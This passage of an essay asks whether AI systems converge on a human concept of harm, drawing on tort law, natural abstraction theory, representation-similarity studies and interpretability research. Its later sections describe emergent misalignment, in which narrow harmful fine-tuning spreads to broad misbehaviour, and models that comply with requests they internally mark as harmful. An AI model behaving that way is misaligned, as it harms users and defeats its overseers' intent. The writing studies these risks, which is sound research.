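But policy does not explain why judges abandoned the but-for test for merging fires. If "cause" were only a label for whoever ought to pay, they could have kept the test and made an exception to liability. They thought it absurd to say that neither fire had burned the timber, so they kept the conclusion that the fires caused the damage and looked for another test. Legal economists have a similar difficulty explaining why courts ordinarily require a causal link. If liability is meant to give people efficient incentives, it should often fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whether or not that person caused it.

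Many of the repairs also left the concept of a cause alone. In Sindell's case, the California court decided who should pay when nobody could find out which DES manufacturer had caused her cancer, without finding that all of them had. Proximate cause is more mixed, since judges have used it both to describe how an injury came about and to protect railways. So the core of the concept seems to correspond to something real, and institutions have settled much of the rest. By the three tests of stability, verdicts on clear cases have mostly survived. Some changes, like the end of the year-and-a-day rule, came from new knowledge, but others came from changed views about fairness.

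An AI system could copy these doctrines, but courts have an easier task in one respect. They look back at one injury, usually within a time limit, and if the claimant fails to prove the claim, they dismiss it and the claimant bears the loss. An AI system that controls traffic signals has to choose tonight's timings even if nobody can prove which plan would do less harm.

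## Do more capable AI systems converge on the same concept of harm?

Judges and jurors mostly share a concept of harm, but an AI system that learned about the world differently might have another concept of it, or might not sort events by harm at all. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives some reason for optimism, because it holds that very different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts when the structure of the world favours them. If harm is one of these concepts, AI systems should keep it as their models improve, much as physicists kept temperature after learning that heat is the motion of particles.

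In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth, who works on the hypothesis, puts the chance that it basically fails at about 10 to 20 per cent. In the extreme version of that failure, people could not even give a very capable AI reliable instructions, because nothing in its model would correspond to their words. An order to avoid harm would then go wrong whatever baseline people chose.

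### When one model must contain another's concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when concepts carry over between models. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables, called *latents*, and Bob's may be entirely different from Alice's. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, $\Lambda$, can be worked out from Bob's latents, whatever they are.

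She has that guarantee if and only if $\Lambda$ meets two conditions. *Mediation* requires that once you know $\Lambda$, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

*Redundancy* requires that you can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the particles in one chunk give you no more information about those in a distant chunk.

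The proof assumes that Bob's latents also satisfy mediation, so they must carry everything that connects the two parts. That includes $\Lambda$, since it can be recovered from either part. For the converse, Bob could choose $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent once $X_1$ is known. His latent then contains Alice's concept only if the concept can be recovered from $X_1$ alone. He could also choose $X_2$, so the concept must be recoverable from $X_2$ alone as well.

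The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Either batch nearly always reveals the majority side, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where 1 bit would mean both sides were equally likely. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of being fair. Similarly, a concept like injury might translate well between AI systems in clear cases, such as a crushed leg, but badly in borderline ones, such as a faint bruise.

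Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Bob could still describe the gas particle by particle. But the theorem does not cover cases where his better model changes those predictions, as when doctors discover that exhaust triggers asthma attacks.

### Fractures, promises and baselines

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss harm, but their conditions can be applied to its components. Suppose a car breaks a man's leg. Let $X_1$ be an X-ray of the leg and $X_2$ the way he walks. You can detect the fracture from either one, and if you already know exactly what the fracture is like, the X-ray adds little to a prediction of his walk. Any system that predicts both correctly and explains how they are connected should therefore represent the fracture in some form. Death meets the conditions about as well, because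 an hour afterwards you can detect it from the heart, lungs or brain alone. These signs also all depend on how long ago the person died, so the natural concept may be closer to "dead for an hour" than to "dead".

Pain meets the redundancy condition less well. A raised pulse, a grimace and a complaint usually occur together, but a stoical patient may show only one of them, and an actor can fake the grimace and the complaint.

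AI systems seem even less likely to converge on a choice of baseline. In the case of Ana, whose doctor gave her the old drug, blood tests and her chart may both show how healthy she was at the end of the year, but nothing in her body or records shows which baseline to compare that with. A system could predict everything that happens to her without a latent for the right comparison.

Entitlement and consent fall in between. Ana's insurance contract, the insurer's database and her own memory all show which drug she was entitled to, so a system that predicts well what happens in hospitals will probably represent that fact. A signed form and two people's memories can likewise show that a patient agreed to an operation. It is much harder to find several records of whether a frightened or half-informed "yes" was good enough. Even a model that represented every promise and signature could leave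 open how much each one matters.

### Weeds and other grounds for doubt

Many people who doubt the natural abstraction hypothesis think most concepts depend on purposes. A gardener needs the concept of a weed, for example, but a botanist who knows exactly the same plants does not. These doubters also think many moralities are consistent with the same facts about the world. Two people can predict all the same events even if one cares twice as much as the other about broken promises, so learning to predict favours neither weighting, though it does favour knowing that people hold both, since they act on them.

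Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Wentworth's post, allows for some overlap between human and AI concepts. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on concepts about action, and much less on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one of his examples, because an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He considers human values heavily reflective. Wentworth agrees that many of them are, since people care about their own emotional states and want some control over their own futures. Both concerns are close to the centre of the concept of harm.

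Another commenter objects that predicting people requires modeling what they value. This is a good reason to expect a capable system to know what people call harm. But that knowledge doesn't by itself give the system a reason to avoid harm, just as being able to predict which plants a gardener will pull up doesn't give a botanist a reason to pull them up.

Richard Ngo asks a related question in *Science-informed normativity* (2022): do people's values converge or diverge as their basic picture of the world improves? In one of his examples, an egoist accepts Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. He now has to give some weight to people who are partly him, which brings him closer to someone who cares about everybody's pleasure. In another example, two people who refuse to coerce others come to see the mind as a collection of parts that want different things. One decides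 that it is coercion when one part makes the rest feel guilty, and the other decides that it isn't. Their values were almost the same before this disagreement, and Ngo doubts that there is a single reasonable answer.

He also mentions people who won't take bets. Their rule fails once they see that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. A rule against ever putting anyone at risk fails in the same way, and the people who wrote it may never have had a particular amount of risk in mind.

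Concepts are harder to extend to stranger cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it may be really unclear what to do. On this view, an AI that learned cell biology could easily keep counting a stabbing as harm, but it might have several defensible ways to apply the concept to a mind with no fixed boundaries.

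### Replacing harm with something cleaner

If harm depends on so many human choices, a simpler concept might replace it, such as *boundary violation*, which means interfering with someone's body, mind or property without their consent. Skin is a fairly natural boundary, because what happens inside it depends mostly on other things inside it. Knight's choking of Phil counts as a violation whatever Knight would otherwise have done. But the concept doesn't cover the man who starves his dog, and it seems to count a surgeon's operation on an unconscious stranger as a violation. Exhaust from the avenue enters everyone's lungs, so somebody must still decide how much counts as a violation. Property lines come from law and custom, and Ngo's example suggests that even the boundary around a person can become unclear when a model divides the person into parts.

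Another candidate is *loss of options*. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for states an agent can no longer reach is an impersonal version. Counting options doesn't require a theory of well-being, but it needs a baseline, as their sushi and vase examples showed. It also misses some obvious harms. A patient who can still do everything she did before, but in constant pain, has lost no options on a simple count. The count also changes as a system's model of the world improves. If the system finds a thousand new routes across a city, closing one street will seem trivial by this measure, even for the people who live there.

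### Do separately trained networks grow alike?

If the structure of the world leads networks to certain concepts, separately trained networks should represent things more alike as they improve. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, calling this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. For each captioned picture in a set, they found the picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. The lists overlapped more when the models were more capable.

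*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise similarity scores between networks. Some popular measures give two unrelated networks a positive score, which rises as the networks get wider relative to the number of items tested. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 40-layer networks allow 1,600 comparisons, so a good match may occur by chance.

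To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times and measured how high the scores went by chance. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, the convergence largely disappeared. The agreement about neighbours survived, and chance contributes little to it. If you list ten neighbours among 1,024 items, two unrelated networks should share only

$$\frac{10}{1023} \approx 1\%$$

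The networks agreed about which items were close to each other, but not about how close.

Other researchers disagree about what similarity remains. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the test set from 1,024 items to millions and found that picture and text models shared fewer neighbours, while the overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable. It also found that the trend towards more agreement levels off in recent language models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks share a pattern of relations between items, even where the distances between those items differ. One of its measures joins all the items in each network with the shortest possible tree of links, then compares how much the trees overlap.

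Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace much of this disagreement to the measures. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, which makes the test finer. This explains at least part of the fall. About 88 per cent of the tree links that picture and text models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeated the neighbour test. The shuffling correction can also mislead when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, corrected scores still rose with model size. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question.

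Two networks could have the same nearest neighbours for each act and still differ in which acts they classify as harm. For example, both might put a punch next to a kick, but one might put them close to an insult and the other far away from it.

The studies of pictures and captions did not test harm, but research on truth offers a closer precedent. *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional representation of truth in language models of various sizes and families. If language models also shared a concept of harm, it could be because the concept reflects the structure of the world or because the models learned from much of the same human writing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, since the models may only have learned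 the same statistics.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

A model that refuses to help with a burglary might represent the request as harmful, or it might only have learned to turn down similar requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They compared a model's internal activity at the end of the user's request with its activity at the end of the whole prompt, which includes formatting that follows the request. Harmful requests grouped together at the first point whether or not the model went on to refuse them, while at the second point requests grouped by whether the model refused.

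They then tested whether these patterns affected the model's answers. They took harmless requests, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and pushed the model's activity in either the harmfulness or the refusal direction. Pushing it in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed at "No" when they pushed it in the refusal direction, although the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests. Training a model to comply with harmful requests barely changed its internal measure of harmfulness.

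So these models have something that works like a concept of harmful requests, but it may not be a single concept. In a post summarising *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers report that the direction for harmfulness varies more across types of risk than the direction for refusal does. The model may group fraud and violence together partly because it was trained to refuse both.

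Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied how models produce harmful text once something has got past their refusals. They scored each of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by how much it contributed to harmful replies, then set to zero the weights that mattered for those replies but not for ordinary tasks. They removed about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The models then gave far fewer harmful replies and kept most of their other abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused too often. They could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

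Orgad and colleagues identified weights using only one type of harm, such as malware, and found that those weights also mattered for other types, such as hate speech. This overlap suggests a unified concept of harm, but training may have created the unity. Models without safety training showed much less separation between harmful replies and ordinary abilities. In one model with checkpoints released from each stage of training, a separation that went beyond refusal appeared only when training began to reward preferred replies over others. The categories also included adult content, which doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off, so the shared weights may reflect what companies prohibit more than what harms people.

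### Bad medical advice that spreads

Stronger evidence for a shared feature comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes how Turner and colleagues got the same effect with harmful advice about medicine, money and extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues then found similar directions in the activity of separately trained models, and used a direction from one model to suppress the misbehaviour in another.

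Orgad and colleagues tested whether the areas depend on the same weights. They identified weights that contributed to the effect in one area, removed them from a fresh model, and then gave that model the narrow training. It still learned to give the bad advice, but it misbehaved less elsewhere. In most cases, removing the weights also reduced this wider misbehavior when the weights came from one area, such as medicine, and the training from another, such as finance.

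Nobody had to tell these models that a wrong dose and a reckless investment belong together, so something inside them already connected the two, though it need not be a concept of harm. Other researchers have linked the effect to "persona features", which suggests that the narrow training strengthens a type of character common in human writing, one who gives bad advice of every kind. Removing the weights behind harmful replies did not reduce emergent misalignment, so a model can have separate mechanisms for recognising a harmful request, refusing it, fulfilling it and behaving badly in general. It isn't obvious which of these would count as the model's concept of harm.

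### Disputed cases

Most of this research uses requests that nearly everyone would call harmful or harmless. If different models all classify a request for malware as harmful, that is little evidence that they would agree on Ana's case. A better test would be to give several models all the facts about her illness and her insurance and see whether they use the same baseline. Even then, agreement could come from similar training, which probably also produced the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found.

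Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification could capture harm completely. Let $O$ be the true classification of cases as harmful or not, and $I$ the information in a system's specification. Young claims that what the specification reveals about $O$ is always less than the total uncertainty in $O$:

$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

The argument is that $O$ must contain information the system lacks because $O$ lies outside the system. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since a system can hold information about things outside it. A town's register, for example, can list every death in the town.

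Young's argument about disagreement is stronger. In a hypothetical example, people's labels for 1,000 medical triage cases have 0.8 bits of uncertainty, and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits. Some of the gap might close if the system learned more about the patients. It might also close if the system learned who labelled each case, because it could then predict each person's answer. In the second case, the system would have learned how the labellers disagree, but not whose answer to follow.

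### Predicting a verdict and acting on it

A natural latent guarantees that the other agent's model contains the information, but not that the agent acts on it. In a small-scale example, Zhao and colleagues' retrained models complied with requests that their internal activity still marked as harmful. Better prediction would probably improve a system's knowledge of what people call harm even if the system had no tendency to avoid harm, because selling people something or deceiving them also requires knowing what they fear.

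Wentworth is optimistic about the concepts, but he doesn't expect current training methods to aim an AI reliably at any goal its builders intend. Armstrong also takes seriously the idea that at some point abilities will extend to new situations much more easily than values do. On that view, a future system might have an excellent concept of harm but a goal that matches it only in the situations its developers tested.

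We can't tell from present models whether more capable systems will converge on the same concept of harm. Orgad and colleagues' main experiments used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the best systems of late 2026, and all of them had learned about harm from people. The experiments did show that the separation between harmful replies and ordinary abilities was greater in larger models. But that trend, found in models that learn from human writing, may not continue in a system that learns mostly from its own experiments. Such a system would be a much better test of whether the structure of the world itself leads systems to the concept.

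A system guided by people's verdicts could miss harms that those people don't know about. Even if it predicted perfectly what the crowdworkers would say, it would treat the traffic lights as harmless, although its own model showed the exhaust reaching the child's lungs. Its designers could instead ask it to predict what the crowdworkers would say if they knew everything it knows. They would then probably agree that the exhaust harms the child. But even if they knew everything about Ana, they might still split over whether her doctor harmed her, and the system would correctly predict the split.
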